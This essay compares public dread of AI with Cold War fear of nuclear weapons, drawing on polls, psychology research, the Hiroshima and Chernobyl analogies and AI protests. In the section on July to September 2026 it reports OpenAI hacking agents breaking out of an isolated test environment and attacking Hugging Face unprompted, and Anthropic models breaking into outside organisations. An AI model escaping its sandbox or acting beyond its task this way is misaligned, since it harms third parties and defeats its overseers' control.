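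A commenter on the forum post *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* thought many machine-learning researchers were cautious because they doubted that abstract arguments can deliver strong conclusions without more direct evidence. This habit has protected scientists from many clever but mistaken arguments, but it works less well for a danger that might give little direct evidence until it was too late to respond.

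*Today's AI Threat*, an essay from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, objects to comparing AI with nuclear war and likens it to nuclear winter instead. On this view, AI disrupts the systems that societies depend on, and its effects spread in complex and uncertain ways. Disinformation and political polarisation are early examples. The essay also warns that equating AI with a sudden nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the most dangerous parts of the arms race.

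If this is the better comparison, weak dread of AI shouldn't be surprising, since even Sagan's publicity campaign about nuclear winter didn't make Americans think a nuclear war was any closer. The nuclear danger also seems to have been hard to feel in this form. However, the essay's early examples are harms that people already live with, and people couldn't use them to judge how likely a loss of control is.

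### Good information and low priority

Even people who judge a danger correctly may not want the government to put it first. In *Priorities for Preventive Action*, Friedman asked 3,000 Americans to compare 100 threats to life, two at a time. Their ranking of which risks had killed more Americans in the past year closely matched the real figures, with a correlation of 0.82. But these beliefs explained little about where they wanted the government to spend money. They placed terrorism 51st for deaths and third for spending. Their spending priorities depended more on whether a risk seemed unfair to its victims and whether they thought the government was responsible for preventing it.

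Of 100 risks, nuclear war ranked first for government responsibility but 21st for spending. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, saw no contradiction, since someone can want the government to maintain nuclear defences but spend less on them. By the same reasoning, the voters who thought in 2026 that AI would probably cause extinction, but left it out of their top two issues, may have been making a judgement about what governments are for. That seems a strange judgement to make about one's own extinction, but Friedman's results are a reason not to assume that low priority means ignorance.

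His results also complicate Weber's view that worry leads to precaution. When he took the other judgements into account, people's worry about a risk did not significantly predict how much they wanted to spend on it. People choosing between two government budgets may think differently from people deciding whether to buy flood insurance.

For AI, the study's main limit is that it tested how well respondents could rank dangers by deaths in a single past year, a measure on which a danger that has never struck will always look small. Respondents ranked them well and correctly recognised that existential risks had caused few deaths.

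### Telling a mistake from a fair judgement

If people dreaded AI less only because its danger was less well established, those who thought nuclear war and loss of control of AI equally likely to kill them should dread both equally. Researchers could test this with a fairly inexpensive survey. They could ask people how likely each is within the next 30 years and how often they worry about each, then look at those who gave the two similar probabilities. If this group worried less about AI, the reason would have to be something other than likelihood, such as the lack of pictures or of an enemy.

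Some people would probably report a probability they had read somewhere but didn't believe, and their behaviour could help identify them. Someone who claims a 20 percent chance of catastrophe by 2040, and has changed careers because of it but sleeps well, seems to believe the number without feeling dread. If they have changed nothing and still save for retirement as before, they may not believe the number, and their calm would then match their real opinion.

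An experiment could also separate the effect of evidence from that of vividness. One group would read a dry account of a new and worrying test result, and another would read a gripping story with no new information. The test result should worry a reasonable person more. If the story had the larger effect, people's fear would depend on how vividly they imagined a danger, as it partly does in the studies of imagined illness.

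*The Day After* gave viewers little new evidence, because they already knew that nuclear weapons destroy cities, but it still made many of them more anxious. So people may dread AI less than they dreaded nuclear war partly because some nuclear dread went beyond the evidence, and those who feel less about AI may be making a smaller mistake than their grandparents did. The AI break-ins of 2026, by contrast, are new evidence, but there is very little to see. Anyone who had been calm only because nothing had happened yet should have become at least slightly more worried after reading about them.

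## Whether AI incidents can do what Hiroshima did

Hiroshima gave people who feared the bomb a real event to think about. Some people who worry about AI expect the public to feel its danger only after something comparable has happened. In a television interview about the warnings of September 2026, a Denver7 reporter told Samuel Jay, who directs AI strategy at MSU Denver, that the world had not fully reckoned with atomic weapons until someone used them. The reporter asked whether people needed such a moment with AI. Jay said they probably did, and that it would have to be a lot more significant than anything so far. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing Jain's poll of voters, had similarly worried that only a crisis would make AI a pressing issue for them.

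Hiroshima didn't frighten everyone at first. In an August 1945 poll, 85 percent of Americans approved of the bombing, which many of them associated with the end of the war. But the bombing proved what the weapon could do, and anyone who later feared a Soviet attack could base that fear on what had happened at Hiroshima.

People who worry about AI have debated online whether an "AI Hiroshima", a disaster that humanity survives, would make a worse one less likely. The argument in favour is that the destruction of two cities showed every leader what nuclear weapons do, which may have made leaders less willing to use them again. An AI system that crashed the financial markets might teach a similar lesson. One reply is that nobody knows whether Hiroshima prevented a nuclear war, because we can't compare our history with one in which the bombing didn't happen, and a nuclear war could still occur.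 A more troubling reply is that people who recover from an AI disaster will have learned that AI disasters are recoverable, and developers may decide that the system needs only minor fixes.

Both lessons can be reasonable, depending on what a person expected. Suppose someone puts the chance that AI will one day permanently escape control at 10 percent, and thinks a contained break-in is three times as likely if it will than if it won't. News of such a break-in should raise their estimate to 25 percent. Someone who thought break-ins were equally likely either way should not change their estimate. Someone who had thought humanity would not recover from the first serious failure should feel some relief, but people can only learn from AI disasters that leave survivors.

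### A room filling with smoke

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that any sign would alarm people in time, for a reason that has little to do with vividness. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) starts from an experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students complete a questionnaire while smoke slowly filled the room. Students reacted 75 percent of the time when they were alone, but only 10 percent of the time when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough.

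Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened over nothing. Each student tries to seem calm while checking the others, who are doing the same. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, because most alarms are false. But everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment. He thinks people mistake uncertainty about what others will think of them for uncertainty about the fire.

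Yudkowsky argued that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can, would never set off such an alarm. Even the people closest to a discovery tend to miss the signs that it is near. Two years before they flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one. At a conference where a panel of well-known AI researchers agreed that general AI was far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He expected disagreement about when general AI would arrive to last until it was very near.

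The record since then mostly supports him. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, a short explainer, lists feats that many people once proposed as signs that general AI was close, such as winning at Go, passing a Turing test and creating art. AI systems have now achieved them without producing broad agreement that general AI is close.

The explainer also distinguishes a fire alarm from a warning shot, such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. Yudkowsky was writing about signs that powerful AI is near, so his argument allows that a disaster could frighten people. One reader replied to his essay that an "AI Chernobyl", in which a fairly simple AI attacked a nuclear power station, might change public attitudes at once. Another pointed out that people respond to fire alarms because schools drilled them as children. By that reasoning, even an unmistakable AI disaster might leave people frightened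 but unsure what to do.

If embarrassment holds people back, warnings from respected insiders should affect them more than incidents do. People can argue about what an incident means, but when the heads of rival companies all say publicly that their own product could end in catastrophe, nobody looks foolish for agreeing. In 2026 the public got both incidents and insider warnings, about two months apart.

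### From July to September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its AI agents could hack, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Nobody had told them to do this, but they were trying to complete the tasks OpenAI had set them. Cho Hyun-suk, an editor at the JoongAng Ilbo in Seoul, later wrote that Hugging Face's investigators had counted 17,600 actions connected with the intrusion in four and a half days, and that one of the company's AI systems had raised the alarm before any person did. According to OpenAI's technical report in August, the agents called themselves a "swarm" or "collective", worried that others would take credit for their work, and rarely gave up. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into outside organisations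 during tests.

The warnings came in September. On the 9th Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance of that within ten years at more than 10 percent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI acknowledged that AI could go "very badly", and Elon Musk of xAI pointed to a 2014 post in which he had called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates told NBC that AI was certainly powerful enough to cause an event that kills a billion people.

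No deaths have been reported from the break-ins. Most people had never used Hugging Face, and their banks, phones and lights kept working. The attack also left nothing to photograph. The English edition of Cho's column appeared with a picture of people who feared AI holding placards outside Downing Street. Unlike earlier AI failures, however, the incidents involved a group of agents acting together towards a goal, which is a little closer to an enemy than a faulty program is.

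### Polls before and after

The gap between the break-ins and the warnings makes a rough natural experiment possible. If the incidents frightened people, answers to the same question should have changed between spring and August. If the warnings did, the change should have come in September. Few questions have readings at the right times. These are the most useful:

| Question | Earlier readings | Reading in September 2026 |
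|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in your day-to-day life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) | 53% |
| AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals | 42% (2023) | 61% |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, conservatives | 45% (2023) | 44% |

The share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points in the year before the break-ins. After a summer of hacking by AI agents and further warnings in September, the share was two points lower, which is too small a difference to count as a change. These figures come from the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), which tracks the question over time, and Quinnipiac's September release.

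Worry about jobs is a likelier cause of the earlier rise. Over the same year, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 percent, and the share of workers worried that AI could make their own job obsolete rose from 21 to 30 percent. The share of Americans who had used AI to research something also rose, from 37 to 51 percent, but the public as a whole did not grow fonder of AI as more people used it. Gallup found a similar shift in results released before the September warnings. The share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in 2026, though it had been 40 percent in 2023, so part of this was a return to an earlier level.

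The Reuters/Ipsos question about society best separates the effect of the warnings from that of the July attack, because Americans already knew about the attack when they answered in August. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported that the September figure was the highest since the pollsters began asking in March. But it was three points above August's, and the September sample was 1,277 people. If August's sample was about as large, chance alone could easily produce a difference of nearly four points. Most people had heard the warnings, since 69 percent said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown.

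Neither question is about survival. Someone who now fears that AI could kill everyone may still find it useful at work, and so would give the same answer about daily life as before.

No pollster seems to have asked about human survival in the same words shortly before the break-ins and again after the warnings. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* comes closest, but its comparison goes back three years. Over that period, concern rose by 19 points among liberals and not at all among conservatives. If liberals are about three in ten American adults, their increase alone would add nearly six points to the national figure.

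Some of that rise probably came earlier. YouGov found that more Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race in June 2025 than in March 2025. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 41 percent were concerned in March 2026 that some technology would end the human race. That question didn't name AI, so it makes a poor baseline.

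The difference between liberals and conservatives also counts against the idea that the events themselves were frightening, because frightening events should have worried people whatever their politics. Perhaps people took their cue from politicians, since Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence and President Trump opposed one. But other evidence shows a smaller divide. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reported a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, which the research firm Public First carried out from 13 to 15 September. Sixty-one percent of people on the right and 72 percent of those on the left saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

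Across all adults the figure was 63 percent. This can't be compared directly with the 27 percent of voters who told Jain's pollsters in early June that extinction was likely, because a moderate risk can be well short of likely. The Politico poll also has no earlier reading, so it can't show whether fear had grown.

All of these questions measure belief or stated concern. The closest to a question about feeling is from YouGov (2026), which asked 1,099 Americans in early April to tick every word that described how they felt about advances in AI. Fifty-four percent ticked "cautious", 47 percent "concerned" and 23 percent "scared". Some of those who ticked "scared" were surely thinking of their jobs. If YouGov asked again and the share ticking "scared" had jumped while "concerned" stayed level, that would be better evidence of dread than anything in the table. For now, the polls give little sign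 that the break-ins changed the general mood, and they don't show whether the warnings made more people fear for human survival.

### Three Mile Island, and a Chernobyl to come

Geoffrey Hinton thinks the events of the summer were a smaller disaster than the one that will get people's attention. In a November 2026 interview with The Guardian, summarised by the Hungarian site 444, he compared them to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. He expected an AI equivalent of Chernobyl that year or the next. Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027* explained that he was referring to the scale of the crisis, not predicting a nuclear accident. His examples were an attack that cuts off electricity over a huge area and one that stops the financial system for a week. He thought people would recover and world leaders other than Trump would come to their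 senses.

Comparing the AI incidents to Three Mile Island overstates, in one way, how frightening the incidents were. The reactor partly melted and nobody died, just as nobody seems to have died in the break-ins. But the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and small children nearby to leave, and around 140,000 people left. No family left home because of the break-in at Hugging Face. Three Mile Island also had cooling towers to photograph, and many people had already seen something like the accident in *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident that had opened in American cinemas twelve days earlier.

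The explosion and radiation at Chernobyl in April 1986 killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months. The Soviet authorities evacuated a city, and the ruined reactor became one of the best-known pictures of the decade. Radioactive dust also reached people who had never heard of Chernobyl, and the British government restricted the sale of sheep in parts of Wales for 26 years. Nothing like this happened in the summer of 2026, but a week without electricity or card payments would reach people at home much as the dust did. Even without a picture, it would probably be easier to feel than any argument about AI.

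AI executives also fear an AI disaster like Chernobyl, according to Lebanon24, because it could permanently damage their technology's reputation, as Chernobyl did for nuclear power. In October Axios reported that AI companies were rehearsing for "the day after" a major AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack, which they expected within six to twelve months.

Sean Lawson, a critic of how people talk about cyberattacks, had heard this before. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) traces the phrase to the 1983 television film about nuclear war. In the 1990s RAND, a research organisation that advises the American military, turned it into a method for war games. A 1996 RAND study imagined Iran launching devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Thirty years later the United States was at war with Iran, and in Lawson's judgement cyberattacks had so far been the least effective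 of Iran's responses. In the intervening years, many exercises and television dramas had depicted a cyber catastrophe. He thinks they follow a script in which disaster is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only afterwards, unless fear of the scenario moves it first. Lawson objects to companies using frightening stories to influence Congress, which he says often backfires, but he doesn't object to planning for emergencies.

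His article came out about three weeks before Hinton's interview, so it doesn't respond to him, and parts of it don't apply well to him. Hinton left Google in 2023 and has no AI product to promote. RAND's players only imagined their attack, whereas OpenAI's agents carried one out. But thirty years of predicted cyber disasters are a good reason to distrust anyone who gives a date, as Hinton has. If 2027 passes without a Chernobyl, people will have another reason to ignore the next warning, even if the danger has grown.

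### How long the fear would last

A disaster can frighten people without changing their opinions much. In 2016, David Konisky, Llewelyn Hughes and Charles Kaylor reported that Americans who had recently lived through extreme weather were slightly more concerned about climate change, but that the effect faded over time. Likewise, within a year of the missile crisis, few Americans still named Cuba as the country's most important problem. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Michael Siegrist and Vivianne Visschers questioned Swiss people whose views on nuclear power they had recorded before the accident. Support had fallen only moderately, and people's earlier attitudes still largely determined what they thought.

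Three Mile Island had a more lasting effect. Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap, who compiled three decades of American polls on nuclear power, found that opposition to new reactors grew after the accident, outweighed support by the early 1980s and was higher again after Chernobyl. The accident alone may not have been enough to cause such lasting opposition. People who lived near a reactor also had a daily reminder, and an antinuclear movement was ready to use the accident. The political scientist Thomas Birkland argued in *After Disaster* (1997) that such groups strongly affect whether a sudden disaster changes policy.

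Jain offered the end of the constitutional right to abortion as an American precedent for a sudden change. Polls before 2022 showed that ending the right was unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. If AI is similar, the calm poll answers of June 2026 are a poor guide to how voters would react to a real catastrophe. However, the court's decision stayed in force and affected new people every day, whereas a blackout ends when the power comes back, and the AI systems people use afterwards will mostly be helping them.

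People could also draw a narrower lesson than Hinton hopes. After a week without payments, a shopkeeper might keep more cash in the till and want better protection for banks, without thinking about human extinction. Nobody needed a theory to imagine nuclear war after Hiroshima, but connecting a blackout to a permanent loss of control would still take most of the argument that people found hard to feel in the first place.

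## Numbing, protest and apathy: which Cold War patterns carry over to AI

In the middle of the Cold War, several of the people who thought hardest about nuclear fear complained that almost nobody could feel the danger. Their complaint contradicts what people who can't feel the danger of AI sometimes assume, that earlier generations had no such trouble with the bomb. If the complaint was accurate, the history of nuclear protest and apathy may offer some idea of what to expect with AI.

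### More than anyone could imagine

Günther Anders, a German philosopher who had fled the Nazis, was living in the United States when he heard about Hiroshima on the radio. In a 1982 recollection quoted on the website Aphelis, he said the news left him in a stupor for years. He couldn't write about it until 1952 or 1953, and even then he did little more than admit that he couldn't imagine what people had made.

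Anders came to think that everyone had this problem. People's power to make things keeps growing, because each machine builds on the last, but their power to imagine and feel stays roughly the same. He called the difference the Promethean gap, after Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods in Greek myth. People can picture killing one man and feel remorse for it, but not killing a hundred thousand. In a line from 1956 that Dawsey (2026) quotes, the capacity to feel "limps behind our deed". *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology* lists other gaps he saw opening in the same way, including one between knowledge and conscience.

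Part of this is the same idea as insensitivity to numbers. But Anders thought it also applied to the people in charge of the weapons. In a 1957 essay he wrote that they too are "fundamentally incompetent", and that nobody was to blame for it. On this view, people could cause a catastrophe without meaning any harm, because they can't imagine what they are about to do. In *Tesis para la Era Atómica*, the Spanish version of theses he gave to students in Berlin in 1959, Anders called modern people utopians in reverse, because they were building a world they couldn't imagine, whereas ordinary utopians imagine one they can't build.

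He also wrote in 1956, two years after fallout sickened the crew of the Lucky Dragon, that his age deserved to be known for its inability to feel fear, though people now remember that decade for its dread. He wanted readers to practise being afraid and to frighten their neighbours too.

Anders's main evidence was his own experience, but his years of stupor over Hiroshima were themselves a reaction to it. In *Anders and the Thermonuclear Condition*, Munster and Sylvest value him partly for taking seriously how easily people live with a weapon that could destroy everything. People do live with it easily, but the Promethean gap is only one possible reason.

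### From Hiroshima to everyone else

In 1962, the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed survivors in Hiroshima. Many told him that soon after the explosion they had stopped feeling anything, although they could clearly see what was happening around them. Lifton called this psychic numbing. It protected them at first, since nobody could have taken in all that horror and kept walking, but in some people it lasted for years.

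Lifton then extended the idea of numbing to people who had never been near a nuclear explosion. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984), a historian's study of American attitudes to the bomb, sets out his argument. People can accept their own death because they expect something of themselves to live on, such as their children, their work or the natural world. A nuclear war could end all of these. Anyone who fully took that in would lose the comfort, so people push the knowledge away and deaden their feelings to carry on with ordinary life. Lifton believed that the fear remained underneath. More speculatively, he traced narcissism, short-lived relationships and the revival of the occult to it.

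The theory of numbing is hard to test because both fear and calm can be taken as evidence for it. Atomic bomb survivors had clearly suppressed their feelings, because they had seen the dead. An American reading about missiles in 1968 had seen nothing like that, so we need evidence that the reader had a feeling to suppress.

Boyer mentions the power failure that darkened much of the north-eastern United States on the evening of 9 November 1965. Many people immediately concluded that a nuclear war had started, although the subject had almost vanished from public discussion by then. This offers a little support for the idea that they had been suppressing their fear for two years, but people who had sat through years of air-raid drills may have made a reasonable guess about why the lights had gone out.

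### Numb, or thinking about something else

Fiske (1987), in *People's Reactions to Nuclear War*, reviewed the available studies for psychologists and found that people believed nuclear war would be horrific but showed little emotion and took little action. Her survey chapter the year before had found the same. This did not surprise her, because most citizens respond to most political issues in much the same way, and she warned her colleagues against insisting that nuclear war ought to be different.

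People who were numb to nuclear war should still feel little when someone raises it, or try to change the subject, whereas people for whom it merely had low salience, because they hadn't been thinking about it, should feel afraid when reminded and then forget again. The surveys fit low salience better, since most people reported fear when asked, and the effect of *The Day After* wore off within weeks. But a numb person could also tell an interviewer that nuclear war is terrifying, knowing that this is the expected answer.

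Better survey questions might have helped distinguish numbing from apathy. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), a review of research since 1987, describes one scale that researchers used to measure psychic numbing. Its questions covered whether people considered nuclear war a critical issue, whether they tried to learn about it, and whether they discussed or blocked their feelings about it. A woman who was busy with a sick father and a mortgage and never thought about missiles would answer most of these questions the same way as someone suppressing terror. Only the part about blocked feelings could distinguish them, and to answer it accurately, people have to notice that they are blocking something.

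Some people were also calm for reasons unrelated to either explanation. One survey that Fiske describes sorted people by their general stance. Romanticists trusted human goodness to prevent a war and reported little anxiety. Altruistic fatalists thought a war was quite possible and that nobody could prevent it, so they tried to do some good in the meantime, and they weren't very anxious either. Survivalists, who stocked shelters and planned escape routes, considered a war likely but expected to live through it, and they didn't report being worried.

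For most of the public, then, the simpler explanation is that they rarely think about the danger, but this can't explain why some people think about a danger every working day and still don't feel it.

### The quiet after 1963

Boyer accepted that numbing might exist but pointed out that it can't explain change over time. If the thought of extinction deadens feeling, it should have done so equally in 1961 and 1971, but Americans behaved very differently in those years.

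In 1957 a group of peace activists started the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) to campaign against nuclear tests. One of its advertisements described Benjamin Spock, the country's best-known baby doctor, as worried and showed him frowning at a little girl. In 1961 a new group, Women Strike for Peace, brought out 50,000 women in sixty cities. The following February, 5,000 students went to Washington to demonstrate and lobby officials.

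In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except underground ones. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, drew only 25 in the spring of 1964 and disbanded. The number of magazine articles about nuclear weapons fell steeply. According to Boyer, 64 percent of Americans in 1959 named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem, compared with 16 percent in 1965. He cites two different collections of polls, so a change in the question may explain some of the drop.

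The relief had little to do with the weapons. The United States carried out more tests in the five years after the treaty, all underground, than in the five years before it. Boyer quotes the physicist Bernard Feld, who thought the treaty might have been a blessing for the environment but called it "an arms-control disaster".

Boyer offers several reasons for the long quiet that followed. People believed the risk had fallen, and he concedes they were partly right, because the risk depends on how likely governments are to use their weapons as well as on how many they have. Once the tests moved underground, there was also much less to notice. The mushroom cloud became a dated picture in school textbooks, and experts discussed missiles in abbreviations that few outsiders could follow. Officials said the weapons existed only to deter the other side. The government also promoted nuclear power with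 extravagant promises, and by 1973 the country had 37 nuclear power stations.

The Vietnam War also drew attention away from nuclear weapons, as television showed people dying there every day. In a 1969 Gallup poll, 63 percent of Americans listed Vietnam among the country's two or three most important problems, and 2 percent listed the danger of nuclear war. Disarmament and nuclear tests were ninth on the agenda at SANE's board meeting in July 1966, and three years later the group dropped "Nuclear" from its name. Young radicals who went to organise in poor neighbourhoods found that residents cared much more about garbage collection than about the arms race.

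With this many reasons for a single quiet period, nobody can say how much each one mattered, but the dates help a little. The Student Peace Union collapsed almost a year before the main American escalation in Vietnam in February 1965, and nuclear power only gained momentum in the middle of the decade. Neither the escalation nor nuclear power can have started the quiet, though both may have prolonged it. The remaining explanations for how it started are the treaty and the easing of tension after the Cuban missile crisis.

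### How protest came back

Boyer says only that the conditions behind the quiet were breaking up by the late 1970s. Most of them in fact reversed. The Vietnam War was over, and the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 had damaged the reputation of nuclear power. That December, NATO decided to station new American missiles in western Europe, and the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The Senate never ratified the latest arms treaty. Ronald Reagan took office in 1981 promising to rearm. Strategists' talk, which had once been reassuring, became alarming as members of his administration publicly discussed fighting and surviving a nuclear war.

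In 1980 the arms researcher Randall Forsberg wrote a short proposal for a nuclear freeze, in which both superpowers would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. On 12 June 1982 about a million people demonstrated for disarmament in New York.

No new pictures or victims set off this protest. *The Day After* appeared more than a year after the New York demonstration. The Soviet Union had become more threatening, but the demonstrators were mostly objecting to their own government's plans, and they could contact that government and vote in its elections.

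### Who did something about it

Very few of the people who said they feared nuclear war did anything about it. Fiske found two clear differences between those who did and everyone else. Activists thought about nuclear war often, and they believed that citizens acting together could make it less likely, a belief psychologists call political efficacy. The activists didn't expect to survive a war, so they weren't optimists in general. In some of the studies they reported more worry and anger than other people, but less hopelessness. They also had friends and relatives who approved of their activism, and many had been active in other causes.

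The link between political efficacy, the belief that one can influence politics, and the intention to act was strong by the standards of social science. But taking action could be what creates the belief. Someone who has collected signatures every Saturday for a year has a good reason to believe that signatures matter. To learn whether the belief causes action, researchers would have to strengthen it in a randomly chosen group and compare that group with others.

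Viewers' responses to *The Day After* fit the idea that frightened people need something to do. Some rang a free telephone number given on television or contacted antinuclear groups, but mainly to ask for information. Fiske advised campaigners to pair any frightening message with an action that ordinary people could take and that might work. She didn't think people who took no action were irrational, since one person's letter to a senator very probably makes no difference.

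Thirty years later, Fond, Volmert and colleagues gave similar advice in *An Unthinkable Problem from a Bygone Era* (2016). They interviewed 20 influential professionals, such as business leaders and people in entertainment, and 32 passers-by in Brooklyn and Chicago. The word "nuclear" immediately made people think of danger, and Hiroshima was the example they mentioned most, but nuclear weapons ranked very low among their concerns. Fond and colleagues concluded that warnings without solutions would only overwhelm people. This is a sensible inference more than a finding, because the interviews didn't test any warnings. But the interviews do show that a famous picture and a known disaster aren't enough to keep a danger on people's minds.

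### When the researchers lost interest too

Most of this evidence is about forty years old. Kause and colleagues searched for research published since 1987, in psychology and other fields, on how people respond to nuclear weapons. They found 256 suitable studies among 18,505 results. Most came from around the end of the Cold War or from after 2020, with few from the roughly two decades in between. Astrid Kause called this gap surprising in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Nuclear Risk Research Gap*, since the weapons had never gone away.

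Kause and colleagues mapped the research but did not repeat the old studies, so they can't say whether the old findings still hold. Their counts do help in judging how reliable the findings are. Only 22 percent of the articles used samples that represented the general population. Four articles reported preregistered studies, nine looked at activists, and eight measured feelings with a validated scale. Most participants lived in the United States. The recent articles are mainly about whether people would approve of using nuclear weapons, so they provide little evidence about dread.

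The finding that people seldom think about nuclear war seems the best supported. Surveys in the 1980s found it, and Lytle and Karl's *Understanding Americans' Perceptions of Nuclear Weapons Risk and Subsequent Behavior* reports it again from two surveys of more than 1,500 Americans. The link between political efficacy and action rests on fewer and mostly older studies, although it agrees with what political scientists know about other political causes. Psychic numbing, the most famous of the three ideas, has the weakest support when applied to people who never experienced a bombing.

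### What each pattern would mean for AI

If these patterns depended on features unique to the bomb, we can't learn anything from them about responses to AI. The table lists the conditions each pattern seems to have depended on.

| Pattern | What it depended on for the bomb | Whether AI has it | What to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbing | For Lifton's survivors, the sight of mass death; for Anders, only a product too big to imagine | Not the first, but certainly the second | Convinced people stay calm even as the evidence grows |
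| Waves of attention | Hostile acts by an enemy, visible tests, and a lack of rival issues | Incidents and warnings, but no agreed enemy and many rival issues | Concern and protest rise after bad news, then fall |
| Relief after a treaty | Governments able to sign, and a visible harm that they could stop | Governments and companies could sign, and some harms are visible | A limited agreement calms people while development continues |
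| Action through a sense of influence | A clear demand, and someone able to grant it | A clear demand, but nobody who can grant it alone | Many agree, and few act |

Anders's version of numbing carries over best, because it never depended on pictures, victims or an enemy. Anders had seen photographs of Hiroshima and still couldn't imagine what people had made. The gap between what people make and what they can imagine is, if anything, wider for AI, because the people who build AI systems don't fully understand how they work. His idea fits Joe Carlsmith, who spent years studying the danger of AI and still couldn't picture it. Carlsmith kept going back to the subject, so his problem can't have been low salience or the avoidance that Lifton's theory would predict.

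Lifton's point about what people hope to leave behind applies to AI, because extinction from any cause would mean losing both children and libraries. But it applies equally to an asteroid impact, and thinking about asteroids hardly numbs people, so the threat to what they leave behind probably isn't enough to cause numbing.

The most worrying pattern is that people relax after a treaty. The 1963 test ban treaty largely ended the fallout that was contaminating children's milk, and most parents then stopped worrying about nuclear war, which could still kill everyone. Laws against AI's visible harms could have a similar effect. A law that kept chatbots away from children, or stopped people from making faked sexual images, would be worth having for its own sake. But it would also remove much of what now makes people angry with AI companies, which could go on training more powerful systems.

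### The marches of 2026

Protesters against advanced AI already have a proposal equivalent to the nuclear freeze. According to Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026), a group called Stop the AI Race wants the head of every major AI company to commit publicly to pausing development of more powerful models if all the others credibly do the same. As with the freeze, nobody would have to stop alone. Public support for the freeze depended on that condition, since most Americans in the 1980s supported a mutual freeze but not a unilateral one.

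Crowds at AI protests have been small. In February more than 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. In March nearly 200 marched in San Francisco, and the organiser, former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history. He led another march there on 11 July. Financial Express put that crowd at about 400, while the Hindustan Times headline was *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*.

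The July marchers did not yet know that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, because the news only came out later that month. The crowds in London and San Francisco did not grow noticeably afterwards, although they should have become much bigger if protest follows bad news. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reported hundreds of people at a London march after the incidents, about as many as in February. In November, after the September warnings as well, about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI in San Francisco, according to an AFP report in Enikos' *Stop The AI Race*. The organisers had announced rallies in about 20 cities, so the worldwide total may still have grown.

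This counts only slightly against the idea of waves, because nuclear protest was slow as well. SANE started three years after fallout hit the Lucky Dragon, and the great New York demonstration took place two and a half years after NATO's decision on missiles. If AI protest followed similar timing, we wouldn't expect large crowds before 2028 or 2029. That prediction is hard to test now, because almost any turnout in 2026 would be consistent with it.

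The low turnout is easier to explain by people's doubt that protest will change anything. A former software engineer at the November rally told AFP that if Anthropic alone slowed down, OpenAI would get ahead, and if the United States alone slowed down, China would. This is a good argument for a treaty, as he intended, but it also gives people a good reason not to protest. An American who wanted a nuclear freeze in 1982 could press a government that owned about half of the world's nuclear weapons. Someone who wants AI development to pause has to persuade several companies and at least two governments, one of which doesn't hold free elections. A Berkeley student at the same rally seemed to accept that the movement had little reach so far, saying that people might hear it as a whisper but that there would be silence if the protesters stopped.

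The people who did march resemble Fiske's activists. The July crowd included AI workers and students, who think about AI all the time and have friends who do too. One of them, Aleesa Carbo, a Johns Hopkins student who does AI research, said marches might not be enough to change anything but could encourage people to contact their representatives. But any march through that part of San Francisco would attract AI workers.

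Few of the marchers' words sound like dread. Trazzi did tell the July crowd that they were in an emergency, but a 33-year-old in London, who had come out to demand an immediate moratorium, kept apologising for how "crazy" and like science fiction his fear of extinction must sound. It is hard to imagine a woman in 1961 apologising for thinking that a hydrogen bomb might kill her children. The protesters have borrowed their images from nuclear weapons and films. At both San Francisco protests, people carried placards calling AI a weapon of mass destruction, and in November the crowd chanted that they didn't want a war of robots. One man carried a picture he had made with AI, which showed humanoid figures labelled as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini dropping out of a race.

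Signing an open letter takes much less effort than marching. More than 100,000 people have signed the Statement on Superintelligence, at least 250 times as many as joined the largest of these marches. The statement, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it.

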